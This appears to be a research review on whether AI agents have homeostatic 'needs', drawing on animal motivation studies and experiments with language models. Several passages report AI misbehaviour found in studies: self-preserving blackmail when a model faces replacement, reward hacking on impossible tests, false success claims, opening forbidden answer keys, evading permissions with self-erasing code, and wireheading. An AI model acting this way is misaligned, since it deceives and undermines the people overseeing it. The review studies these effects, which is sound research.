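One result looks less like the effect of a gauge. When the researchers asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote code with fewer comments, even though a word like "grapefruit" doesn't affect how much explanation the code needs. Still, a gauge with a false reading could have the same effect. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on full will stop for petrol less often, even though their desire for petrol hasn't changed.

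Steering along the preference direction in Gemma also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering the opposite way made the model refuse some harmless ones. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews work on emotion vectors and a "functional welfare axis" and argues that experiments can show that a state affects behaviour without settling what role it plays. To show a need, researchers would also have to identify a deficit that determines the state. Low expected success is a deficit only in the loose sense that any unfinished task leaves something to do.

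### Foraging agents that can run low

Agents that have to survive in a simulated world are a more natural place to look for needs, since they can run out of something. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for keeping health, food, drink and energy above half their maximum. But in their main analysis they probed the agents' hidden states for position, not for food or energy, and did not alter those states to see how behaviour would change. The probes did no better than chance unless the researchers had also trained the network to predict the agent's position.

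*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) comes closer to measuring hunger. It relates agents' estimates of future reward to their satiety (how well fed they are), but only as a correlation. It also compares agents with and without satiety as an input. Those with the input wasted less food and often paused in front of food before eating it. The input evidently helped them, but the comparison doesn't identify an internal state that made them wait.

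Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, did test whether the network used the quantity to control behavior. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train a network to control simulated foragers so that they finished with as much stored resource as possible. Foragers could sense only their immediate surroundings, so another forager nearby could be a sign of food. When the researchers removed the food after training, the foragers gathered together, and they gathered more closely when their stores were low.

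In the network the researchers analysed, the values of two of the 40 hidden units changed with the size of the store. The researchers held those units at the values they take when the store is low, while the actual store stayed higher, and timed how long a forager took to reach a stationary neighbour.

| Actual store | Steps with the units held at "low" | Steps with the units free |
|---|---|---|
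| 20 | 86 | 1,411 |
| 25 | 507 | 3,192 |
| 30 | 627 | 8,476 |
| 35 | 709 | Not within 10,000 |

The forager approached sooner at every level, although its actual store had not changed. This is good evidence that the network uses its record of the store. Chaturvedi and colleagues caution that the size of the effect varies between training runs. Holding two unrelated units at similarly extreme values would help check that the effect is specific.

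It is not yet evidence of a need, because the size of the store was the assigned objective. During training, approaching a neighbour could lead a hungry forager to food. The foragers still approached neighbours in a world without food, where doing so gained them nothing, but that could be a habit from training, like the robot's detour to a charger on a short route. A broader experiment would hold the same two units at "low" during other decisions, such as when to leave a patch of food, including some where the store did not affect the objective.

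## Does the state change action in unrelated contexts?

The foragers may have approached their neighbours only out of habit, and an animal that approaches food may likewise only be reacting to the sight of it. To tell such reactions from motivation, Philip Teitelbaum proposed that an animal is motivated to obtain something if it will perform an arbitrary response to get it (Berridge, 2011).

A response is arbitrary if it has no built-in connection with the outcome. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a review of farm animal welfare, points out that apparent preferences can be automatic, as when bacteria move up chemical gradients or plants grow towards light. A better test is to reward an animal for pressing a lever down, or for circling one way, and then see whether it can learn to do the opposite. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* likewise treats freezing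 in response to a stimulus as a reflex that requires no goal, whereas an animal that will learn any action to obtain a stimulus has that stimulus as its goal.

Suppose a charger supplies power only after the delivery robot sounds its horn twice, and later only after the robot has stayed silent for ten seconds. If the robot has only a fixed link between a low gauge and turning toward chargers, it will reach the charger but get no power. If it learns both rules, it has charge as a goal. But it might seek charge only to finish its deliveries, and reinforcement learning often teaches agents arbitrary actions that help with the assigned objective. Teitelbaum's criterion therefore rules out reflexes but not planning for the assigned objective. To show a need, the robot has to perform the arbitrary response for charge that it can't use.

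### A protocol for agents

An experimenter could run the robot's battery down on a long morning round, then move the robot to a room where it has never charged. There it sorts parcels while a cable powers its motors without charging the battery. A technician will swap the battery that evening, so adding charge won't help with the sorting or the next day's work. The robot has learned that pressing a certain button adds charge, and each press takes a little time away from sorting.

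The experimenter also needs a comparison, because any low number with a flashing warning might disrupt the robot's work. The display could show the humidity in the depot as well, with the same range and the same warning. If a is the action of pressing the button, the effect of interest is

E = [P(a | charge low) − P(a | charge high)] − [P(a | humidity low) − P(a | humidity high)].

If the robot presses the button in 30% of trials when its charge is low and 10% when its charge is high, the difference is 20 points. If the corresponding figures for humidity are 18% and 10%, the difference is 8 points, which leaves 12 of the 20 points specific to charge.

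It matters which actions change, because a need, unlike Hull's general drive, should favour particular ones. If a low battery made the robot slower and more hesitant at every task, the effect would extend to unrelated contexts but would be more like a mood than a need for charge. Most of the evidence from language models is of general effects like this.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues call their emotion directions "emotion vectors". They built each one from 1,200 short stories for one emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over those stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

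The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user claims to feel great after taking Tylenol, changing only the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg raises the reading for "terrified". The vectors also affect choices that have little to do with the stories. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words for an activity also lowered the activity's preference score by 303 points on average. Across 35 emotions, how well a vector's reading tracked preference had a correlation of 0.85 with how much steering with that vector changed preference.

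The largest effects came from steering the model while it acted as an agent. In one test, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not attempt blackmail. They steered with a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the activations' typical length.

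| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" is not just a general effect of negative emotion. Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at high strength, when Alex was more likely to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage. There is also some evidence without steering, since across six versions of the scenario, those with more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings even before the model began its reply.

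The same vector affected reward hacking, which here means passing a programming test in a way that defeats its purpose. The researchers gave Claude seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they steered strongly away from "desperate" to about 70% when they steered strongly toward it. In the examples they describe, the steered model could cheat while writing calmly, so the vector does not work only by making the text sound desperate.

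In one of these tasks, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than its tools allowed. The "desperate" reading rose as Claude's attempts failed, and it was high while Claude considered a shortcut that worked only for evenly spaced numbers. The reading fell when the shortcut passed the tests. This looks like a state that arises from a lack of success and makes the model more willing to cheat.

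But the failed tests and the shortcut belong to the same task, and passing the tests is the assigned objective, so a model that merely tracked its failures would also have reason to look for another method. The steering results show that one direction can influence behaviour in different settings, but the researchers produced the state themselves in those experiments. To follow the protocol, they would need to let Claude fail a coding task and then give it an unrelated decision, such as which of two essays to edit.

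### A maze without emotional meaning

The stories used to derive the emotion vectors describe situations in which people feel those emotions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started instead from a task with no emotional content. In the version Williams describes, a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned its position in a maze from text that showed an emoji for each neighbouring tile, and it answered with N, E, S or W. One emoji earned points, another lost points, and a third took away a tiny amount per step. The emoji included a ruler and a card index, and the results held when the researchers swapped which ones they rewarded.

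The researchers call the rewarded tile Gold, the punished one Mold and the ordinary one Path, although the model never saw these names. After training, they averaged the activations at moves onto each kind of tile and computed

v_Gold = mean(h | Gold) − mean(h | Mold or Path),

with the corresponding formula for Mold. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as if they were the ends of a single axis.

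Part of this could be an artefact of the subtraction. If the activations for the three kinds of tile were equally different from one another, and Mold and Path counted equally in the average, the cosine between the vectors would be −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite. As a check, the researchers subtracted only the Path average, which would give +0.5 for equally different activations. The vectors were still nearly opposite.

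The vectors also had effects outside the maze. Steering with the Mold vector made the model answer questions about itself more negatively, refuse more requests and express less confidence in its factual answers. On maths problems, the model got stuck repeatedly correcting itself. Steering with the Gold vector had roughly the opposite effects. Readings along the axis also differed between correct and incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions.

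Han and colleagues argue that the axis existed before the maze training. Their main evidence is that vectors from the trained model had the same effects when added to a copy that had not been trained on the maze. If training had created the axis, the untrained copy should not have responded this way. But vectors computed from the untrained copy's own moves in the maze did not line up with positive and negative emotions. Training seems to have connected the tiles to a direction the model already had.

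Reward may not be essential to these effects, which largely remained when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output. Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, repeated the maze experiment and found a cosine between the Gold and Mold vectors of −0.54 in Qwen3-4B and −0.86 in the larger Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze, it was +0.09. Learning which moves are right may be what connects the tiles to the axis, but a single failed run in a different model family is weak evidence.

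The maze shares few cues with the other tasks, so these results are good evidence that the axis is general. They are weaker evidence of a need, because stepping on a bad tile loses points but does not leave the model short of anything, and backtracking on a maths problem is not an attempt to reach Gold. It would also help to know whether a model that had just lost points in the maze would doubt its next maths answer without steering.

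### Producing the state without steering

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, came closer to the protocol by producing frustration through ordinary conversation. They repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, and compared the results with equally long conversations in which they replied neutrally. Another model rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply at 4.6 out of 10 after four of its answers to everyday requests were rejected, compared with 0.3 in the neutral conversations.

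In a separate set of 72 scenarios, Gemma could then misbehave, for instance by falsely claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or opening a forbidden answer key. After seven rejections it misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Probes for frustration and desperation, trained on other text, helped predict when it would misbehave. A one-standard-deviation increase in either reading raised the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.27, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%.

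Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 points more common. This is a poor example of an unrelated context, because an answer key is useful to a model whose answers keep failing. In one transcript, Gemma wrote that it had run out of logical approaches. When the researchers had it correct arithmetic errors, a task to which the earlier rejections were irrelevant, it did no worse than usual.

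Steering toward desperation did not reproduce the effect either. It reduced misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering in a random direction did. The steering was weak, so Jhaveri and colleagues do not rely much on this result. They also note that in other research, hidden positive or negative states reliably influenced choices in five of seven models, but not in Gemma 3 27B. A stronger effect might appear in another model, but in this one the rejections changed behaviour mainly where there was a practical reason for the change.

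Jiang and colleagues found that their models commented their code less when they used a preferred word. The experiment also had a better control for salience. Asking for other words made little difference, and models that had learned to avoid a word showed the opposite effect when they had to use it. So a learned preference can affect an unrelated task without steering, and the effect is not just a reaction to an odd instruction. But the models lacked nothing in this experiment, and the change in their code did not help them get anything.

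The closest equivalent of Teitelbaum's arbitrary response comes from *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026), which gave language models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation that they rated as making them less happy. Williams notes that this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others, and that models may have learned that certain topics are inappropriate. If so, they could end those conversations and report disliking them without a common state causing both.

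The models could also tell what the tool did from its name, "end_conversation". In a stricter version, the researchers would give the tool a meaningless name and let each model learn its effect by using it. They would then reverse the rule, so that the conversation ended only if the model didn't use the tool. A model that adapted to the reversal would at least have ending the conversation as a goal, though perhaps only because it had learned in training that such conversations should end.

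### Does the vector represent the situation?

People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction found in emotional stories may represent the situation rather than an emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) develops this explanation using the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published with that model. On this view, the "desperate" direction partly represents something like "an agent under pressure that is running out of options". The model would then continue as such agents usually do in its training text, and steering would work because the emotion is correlated with the situation.

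Peiris cites a case in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during its real attempts and dropped once it settled on a trivial version of the problem. After a brief rise, "hopeful" and "satisfied" became dominant as the model presented a wrong proof. In other episodes, steering toward positive emotions led to more destructive actions, while steering toward "paranoid" or "perfectionist" made the model stop and think. Since perfectionism is a personality trait and not an emotion, Peiris suggests that both directions move the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

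These cases fit the situational explanation, but they don't count strongly against an emotional one, because people also feel satisfied with a wrong proof if they believe it is right. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating in the coding tests, the steered model should have seemed desperate. But desperate people can appear composed. Peiris later describes the same result as a change in tone without a change in outcome, but Sofroniew and colleagues found the reverse.

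Peiris proposes to settle the matter with a second tool, the sparse autoencoder. This network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic had used such features to study episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, the model got around its permissions with code that erased itself afterwards. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but the system card does not give readings from the emotion vectors for these episodes. If those readings were flat, the vectors would not be capturing whatever drives concealment.

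That would not rule out a role for desperation in cheating on tests. To investigate this, Peiris suggests checking whether, in episodes where tasks failed, features associated with cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they did, desperation might be a by-product. Timing alone can mislead, though, since an early feature might cause the later state, which then contributes to the cheating. Removing the features and the state in turn, while leaving the other in place, would be more informative.

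A need for charge should also make the delivery robot work to recharge itself only when its own battery is low. To test this, the experimenter could tell it that another robot is nearly out of charge, using the same words and warning as for its own battery. A general representation of "a robot is low on charge" should respond in both cases, and might have similar effects on behaviour.

### Does it represent a belief about value?

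Han and colleagues describe their axis as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals, and such an estimate can be a belief. Williams gives the example of a chess player who keeps track of a game without much pleasure or displeasure. People can also become more anxious as they get closer to a goal, even though their chances look better than ever.

The maze results fit this explanation fairly well. A gauge of success would produce doubt and backtracking, as with the value axis that Jiang and colleagues found, where readings depend on whether answers are correct. Supervised fine-tuning could teach the model which moves are right, just as reward does. The model's more negative answers about itself are less obviously useful, but text about failure is usually negative, and a language model might reproduce that association. The blackmail results are harder to explain this way,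 because "happy" and "sad" presumably go with opposite beliefs about how things are going, yet both reduced blackmail.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the deficit without changing the chance of success. Low charge doesn't affect the robot's work in the sorting room, so if the robot understands this, its estimate of success should stay the same at any battery level. If the state still varied with the battery and still led the robot to press the button for charge, it would have to be something other than an estimate of success.

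Williams suggests looking for actions that aim at the state itself, as when a person takes a painkiller for a headache. None of the three studies Williams examines (Sofroniew et al., Ren et al. and Han et al.) tested for this. The robot might have a switch that made its gauge read "full" without charging the battery. If it used the gauge only for information, it would have no reason to make the reading wrong. Pressing the switch would therefore suggest a need, but leaving it alone would not rule one out, since a hungry animal normally looks for food rather than a way to stop feeling hungry.

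Studies of mood in animals offer another way to test a state's effects in a neutral setting. An animal learns to approach after one cue to get a reward, and to hold back after another to avoid a punishment. The experimenter then presents a cue halfway between the two. Animals in a negative state are more likely to hold back, as if they expected the punishment. The cue is unrelated to what caused the state, so this would be a good test of carry-over. Williams notes that none of the three studies tried it. But an agent that believed things were generally going badly might hold back too, so the test would again need a deficit that doesn't change the agent's chance of success.

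### Does it represent a character's feelings?

A language model can write as an angry customer or a frightened child, so it has to represent emotions that belong to other characters. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for vectors specific to Claude's assistant character, using dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. Each set was much the same whether the assistant or the user was speaking, and when the researchers relabelled the two as "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current text, and nothing in them seems to mark the assistant's emotions as the model's own.

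Williams takes this as evidence against treating the vectors as the model's feelings, because being upset is different from thinking that a friend is upset. The vectors may be closer to beliefs about what a character feels. But Williams does not think the overlap settles the question, since people probably also use some of the same brain machinery for their own emotions and other people's. Some later process in the model might treat the assistant's emotions differently.

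The assistant acts on its emotions in a way that it doesn't act on the user's, but it could be playing a part, as an actor plays an angry king. Williams distinguishes two forms of this role-play explanation. A model might start playing a part because something in the prompt suggests it. For example, Ren and colleagues asked models which of two experiences had made them happier, which implies that they can be happy. Alternatively, the assistant may itself be a part that the model learned to play during training. In favour of role-play, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors were active when Claude spoke as the usual assistant and when it played a sad character at a user's request.

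If the assistant is a part the model plays, its apparent states should change when the model takes on another persona. Williams reports that preferences did change this way in experiments by Gilg and colleagues, but none of the three main studies directly tested whether emotions do. Some philosophers reply that mental states would belong to the persona, so changing the persona should change them.

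A need state, as defined here, could belong to a persona. If a real shortage made the assistant desperate, and this led it to work for the missing resource in unrelated tasks, it would meet the definition even if the model was in some sense playing a part. But the role-play explanation does call into question whether the shortage has to be real, since a model could play a desperate character without lacking anything.

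An experiment could separate the effect of an agent's real shortage from the effect of a shortage in a story it is writing. Suppose an agent has an account of credits that pay for its tools, and its current job needs none of those tools. The experimenter nearly empties the account and asks the agent to write as a wealthy merchant, or fills the account and asks it to write as a beggar. From time to time, the agent can call a tool with a meaningless name, which it has learned adds a credit to its own account. The effect follows the character if the agent calls this tool more often when writing as the beggar, whatever its own balance, and follows the deficit if it calls the tool more often when its own account is low, even while writing as the merchant.

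## Does the state subside, and do its effects reverse, when the need is met?

A hungry animal loses interest in food once it has eaten enough. If the robot in the sorting room needs charge in a similar way, then once its battery is full, it should go back to pressing the charging button in about 10% of trials instead of 30%. Any other effects of the low battery should also reverse.

Many agents stop pursuing something once they have it, even if they didn't need it. Claude's "desperate" reading fell when its shortcut passed the tests, but passing the tests also finished the task, so the drop alone doesn't show that a need was met. An experimenter therefore has to know what satiation should look like and how it differs from finishing a task.

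### The value of the next helping

Keramati and Gutkin give a formula for how much an outcome should be worth as a need subsides. An agent has several internal levels hᵢ, such as its water and its temperature, each with a set point hᵢ*. The drive is

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

and reward is the fall in D. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive grows with the deficit.

Suppose one variable has a set point of 10 and a level of 4, with n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square of the deficit. Three helpings of 3 units each have these effects.

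| Helping | Level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 |

The food is the same each time, but the first helping gives the agent three times as much reward as the second, and the third gives a negative reward.

The gradual decline in reward depends on the exponents n and m. If they were equal, the drive for a single variable would be the size of the deviation, and the helpings would give rewards of 3, 3 and −3. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, partly because rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. An artificial agent might lack this property, so constant interest in charging until the battery is full would not rule out a need.

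With the squared drive, a helping of k units at a deficit of d pays

d² − (d − k)² = 2dk − k².

For small helpings this is close to 2dk, so the value of food is roughly the amount multiplied by the deficit. Monkeys show a similar pattern. In *Measuring and modeling the interaction among reward size, delay to reward* (2009), macaques had to tell red from green, and a cue on each trial showed how large the reward would be and how long they would wait for it. They completed more trials correctly for larger rewards, and fewer when the delay was longer or when they had already earned a lot. The three effects multiplied:

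P = f(R) × g(T) × s(W),

where P is the fraction of correct trials, R the size of the reward, T the delay and W the reward already earned. So if satiation halves a monkey's performance for a large reward, it should also halve it for a small or delayed one.

Miller's argument predicts this pattern for a single state with proportional effects. However, the researchers inferred satiation from accumulated reward, which rises along with time and effort, so some of the decline could be tiredness. Rewarding the animal before the session starts or taking a blood measure such as osmolality would help separate satiation from tiredness.

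### Feeding the animal first

Feeding an animal beforehand is one form of devaluation, in which an experimenter makes an outcome less valuable and checks whether the animal works less for it. When a rat has been trained to press a lever for food, the lever usually delivers none during the test. Otherwise the rat could learn from each mouthful that it no longer wanted food, and the experimenter would be measuring this new learning. Without food, a drop in pressing has to come from what the rat already knows about the lever and from its present state.

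Satiety can be specific to one food. A rat can learn to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar water. If it then eats its fill of pellets, it will typically press less for pellets but keep pressing for sugar water. Tiredness or general contentment would reduce pressing on both levers.

The robot could have a second button that adds coolant, which is equally useless in the sorting room. The experimenter would charge the battery overnight and leave the coolant low. If the robot needs both, it should press less often for charge and about as often as before for coolant. If it presses less often for both, the full battery may only have made it less active. If a low battery had disrupted the robot's sorting, the experimenter should also check that charging ends the disruption.

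### Finishing a job

Devaluation does not distinguish satiation from completing a task. A robot told to collect ten parcels stops after the tenth, and further parcels have no value to it. It may still do its other jobs as before, in which case it would also pass the test for specific satiety.

One way to tell the difference is to change the level without any action by the agent. Suppose a robot has collected four parcels when someone adds six to its pile. It stops if its job is to keep ten parcels in the pile, but carries on if its job is to fetch ten itself. If someone then takes six away, the robot that keeps ten in the pile starts again, whereas one that had already fetched its ten would do nothing.

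Refilling and draining therefore show whether the behaviour follows a level or a count of completed actions. But the second robot has been told to maintain the level, so it doesn't need parcels, just as a thermostat doesn't need warmth. To test for a need, the experimenter has to make the same changes when the level is irrelevant to the assigned objective.

In the sorting room, that would mean draining the battery, filling it and draining it again while the robot does nothing to affect it. If the robot has a need for charge, it should press the button less once the battery is full and more once it is drained again. The second draining helps rule out other reasons the robot might have stopped pressing, such as having learned that the button slows its sorting.

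Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal experiment that comes close to this. Thirsty animals quickly learned to peck a new key when it delivered water to the mouth, and later stopped as their thirst declined. Others never learned to peck the key when it delivered the same amount of water directly to the stomach. Similarly, Berridge describes rats that would not press a bar for stomach feeding.

Yet water in the stomach did satisfy thirst. When animals received different proportions of water by mouth and directly into the stomach, when they stopped depended only on the total. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that taste gives the animal an estimate of how much an outcome will reduce its drive, and that this estimate determines what it learns. The drive itself changes with the water that reaches the body.

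An experimenter should judge whether refilling satisfies a robot by how often it presses a button whose effect it already knows, not by whether it learns to seek that kind of refill. A slow charge through the floor might satisfy the robot without teaching it to park there. The robot must also be able to detect the new level, because otherwise nothing would cause even a genuine need to subside.

### A cue for salt and a lever for sugar water

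Salt is an unusually clear case of a need changing an outcome's value. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats with normal sodium levels licked less when they tasted a salty solution, and their dopamine neurons' activity fell below baseline. After the experimenters depleted the rats' sodium, the rats licked the same solution vigorously and dopamine activity rose sharply.

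The sodium researchers know of no food other than salt that can switch between punishing and rewarding an animal in this way. According to Yoshida and colleagues, however, any nutrient should become punishing once an animal is at its set point. If the switch is as rare as the sodium researchers believe, an experimenter should expect a satiated agent to lose interest in charge but not necessarily to avoid it.

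An animal may also respond to a new need without having learned to. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* discusses Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge's study of rats that had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a small stick sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later extremely salty water sprayed into the rat's mouth. The rats came to dislike the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

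The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next time the stick appeared, without any salt water, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never experienced salt as pleasant, so past reward could not have taught them to approach the stick when they were short of salt.

Another experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, seems to show the opposite. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters later tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water would have relieved their thirst and pellets would not.

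Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, before they saw the lever or chain. In the test, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Dickinson and Balleine call this dependence on earlier experience incentive learning.

The two results may differ because of how close each response was to its outcome. The stick came just before the salt, but a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats trained while hungry still pressed the lever often when full, but did not then open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when later hungry, but often opened the flap.

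*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests that innate brain circuits can adjust the value of an outcome that seems imminent, but that actions further from the outcome depend on learned values. The flap may also have smelled of food, which would explain the result without any role for timing. A later, more careful experiment found that incentive learning mattered only a little for actions just before the outcome and more for earlier ones.

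The salt result suggests a demanding version of the test. A robot could train with a battery that is always full and learn to avoid chargers because they slow it down. If it sought a charger the first time its battery ran low, in a room where charge had no use, past reward for charging could not explain the behavior. Failing this test would mean little, because evolution gave rats circuits for salt, while a network that has never had a low battery has no comparable reason to respond to one. A language model could also have no need for charge and still respond sensibly to a low battery, because it has read about batteries.

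Incentive learning can make a need appear to persist for a while after it has been met. If the robot has only ever charged when its battery was low, it may keep pressing the button when the battery is full, like the rats at the lever. Before concluding that nothing has subsided, the experimenter should let it charge a few times with a full battery, using a cable instead of the button, then disconnect the button and test again. If the robot now presses less, it has applied what it learned about charge to an action it did not practise with a full battery. The experimenter should also record a response closer to the outcome, such as opening the cover of the charging port.

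### An agent that can reset its own needs

When an experimenter refills a battery, the gauge changes too. Letting the agent alter only the gauge can separate the two. An agent that tampers with its own reward signal is wireheading, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied this in agents with artificial needs.

The main task was a small grid world in which an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned the agent up to 1 point. The agent also had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each started at 0.5 and grew with every step until a suitable event reduced it. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent received any fall in the drive as reward.

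This limits how much relief the agent can collect. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75,

because every intermediate value cancels. If needs grow and the agent relieves them again, the later reward only repays the earlier loss. The same limit holds if later rewards count for less.

In some runs, Metoyer made one of the agent's seven actions reset all three needs to zero. The agent could earn at most 0.75 this way. In a check of 200 layouts with the reset available, the best routes that reached the goal earned at least 1.46 and used the reset only once or twice, so the agent still had good reason to reach the goal.

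Even so, only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task with a key and a locked door, none of the 20 runs with the reset learned the task, while all 20 without it did.

The agents chose almost at random among all seven actions, so their resets don't show that they had acquired an appetite for resetting their needs. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was typically between 1.84 and 1.94, where 1.95 would be perfectly even. A random policy would press the reset on 14% of steps. The agents whose needs grew slowly pressed it on only 6% or 10% of steps, depending on a training setting, and those whose needs grew quickly pressed it on 27% or 19%.

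Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected more than 90% of the relief available. Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already satisfied the needs so well that the agents had little left to learn from relief, and that frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. This explanation is untested but fits the training records. Nearly all the agents reached the goal early on, and few of those that later failed had ever learned to reach it reliably.

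A satisfied agent has little reason to press, so the low rate of pressing is not conclusive by itself. The higher rate when needs grew quickly might also indicate some regulation. But the behavior looks like a learning failure because the other choices were nearly random too, even though reaching the goal would have earned much more reward. Researchers could test for an appetite by setting a trained agent's needs high or low directly and measuring how often it pressed the reset. This would be straightforward because Metoyer gave the agents their need levels as an input.

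The agents succeeded at the task again when each press carried a large enough penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, but with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. The penalty applied during training, so it changed what the agents learned and did not measure how much a trained agent would give up for relief. The needs also helped when the agents could not reset them. In the same setting, 20 of 20 runs succeeded with needs but no reset, 11 of 20 with only the task reward, and 1 of 20 with needs and a reset that carried no penalty.

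### Which change satisfies the agent?

The needs of Metoyer's agents did not correspond to a battery or any other resource. The reset satisfied those needs completely, although the agent had not opened a door or picked anything up. For the delivery robot, restoring the resource would differ from altering the gauge.

The experimenter could fill the battery while leaving the gauge stuck on "low", or drain it while the gauge reads "full". If the robot believes the gauge, it will act on the reading whether or not it needs charge, so this test alone provides little evidence. For the test to be informative, the robot has to know the gauge is wrong, perhaps because it has learned that a red light means the reading is stuck.

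Suppose a robot knows that its battery gauge is faulty. If it still seeks charge whenever the gauge reads "low", even when the battery is full, its state depends on the reading. If it seeks charge only when the battery is actually low, whatever the gauge reads, the state depends on the charge. A robot that merely tracks its charge would not seek more in either case. Animals can also respond to a misleading signal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their need.

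The internal form of the test is similarly ambiguous, because after a refill, a probe for charge will give a new reading whether or not the robot needs charge. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* raises the same problem for brains, where it is unclear whether certain neural signals represent the internal state or the drive.

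In the worked example, the drive is 9 at a level of either 7 or 13, which suggests a way to tell drive from level. A component that responds equally at both levels is following the distance from the set point. This test would not work for a battery whose set point is full charge, because it cannot charge any further, but it would work for temperature or for a robot whose set point is 80%.

Finding such a component would not be enough, since a robot told to keep its temperature at 10 degrees would also have a use for the distance from 10. The experimenter could refill the battery in the sorting room and hold the component at the value it had when charge was low, much as Chaturvedi and colleagues did with two units in their foragers. If the robot starts pressing the button again, and stops when the experimenter releases the component, then the component is probably part of what made it press.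 Otherwise, the component's fall after a refill may have had no effect on behaviour.

### Telling a language model to keep a level steady

Designers can build agents around a drive function, but language models do not usually have one. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could act as if they had one when instructed to. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

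The prompt told the model that it was an agent in a simulation and that a number represented a level inside its body. At each step, it chose how many potatoes to eat. The level then changed according to

H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + Δ_t,

where a_t is the number of potatoes and Δ_t is a random whole number from −5 to 3. On average, the level dropped by 1 per step if the model ate nothing, so eating about one potato per step would keep it steady.

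The model earned 1 point for each potato and had no penalty while the level was within 10 units of the target. Outside that range, it lost 10 points per step for every unit of distance from the target. At 11 units too high, it therefore lost 110 points per step, far more than it could earn from a few extra potatoes. A second version had two levels, each with its own food. The researchers ran each model ten times per task, for 100 steps per run, and showed it the full history of its actions and rewards.

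Some runs went well throughout, but in many the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. They then sometimes raised a level far beyond its target, in some cases by eating more and more at each step, or neglected one of the two levels. Sometimes they also fell into repetitive patterns that the task did not require. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these failures by reading the records, and note that the context window was far from full when the failures began.

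They compare the failures to the behaviour of an optimiser that pursues one objective without limit, but also suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier actions. A model that has eaten three potatoes on each of the last ten steps may choose three again because the pattern is in its context. This could explain the overeating without any growing desire for potatoes or points.

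To test this, researchers could give a model the same current level with two invented histories, one of large helpings and one of small ones. If the model eats more after the history of large helpings, it is following the pattern. The random changes are also a small version of the refill control, because they sometimes raise the level without the model eating. A model that regulates the level should eat less after these increases.

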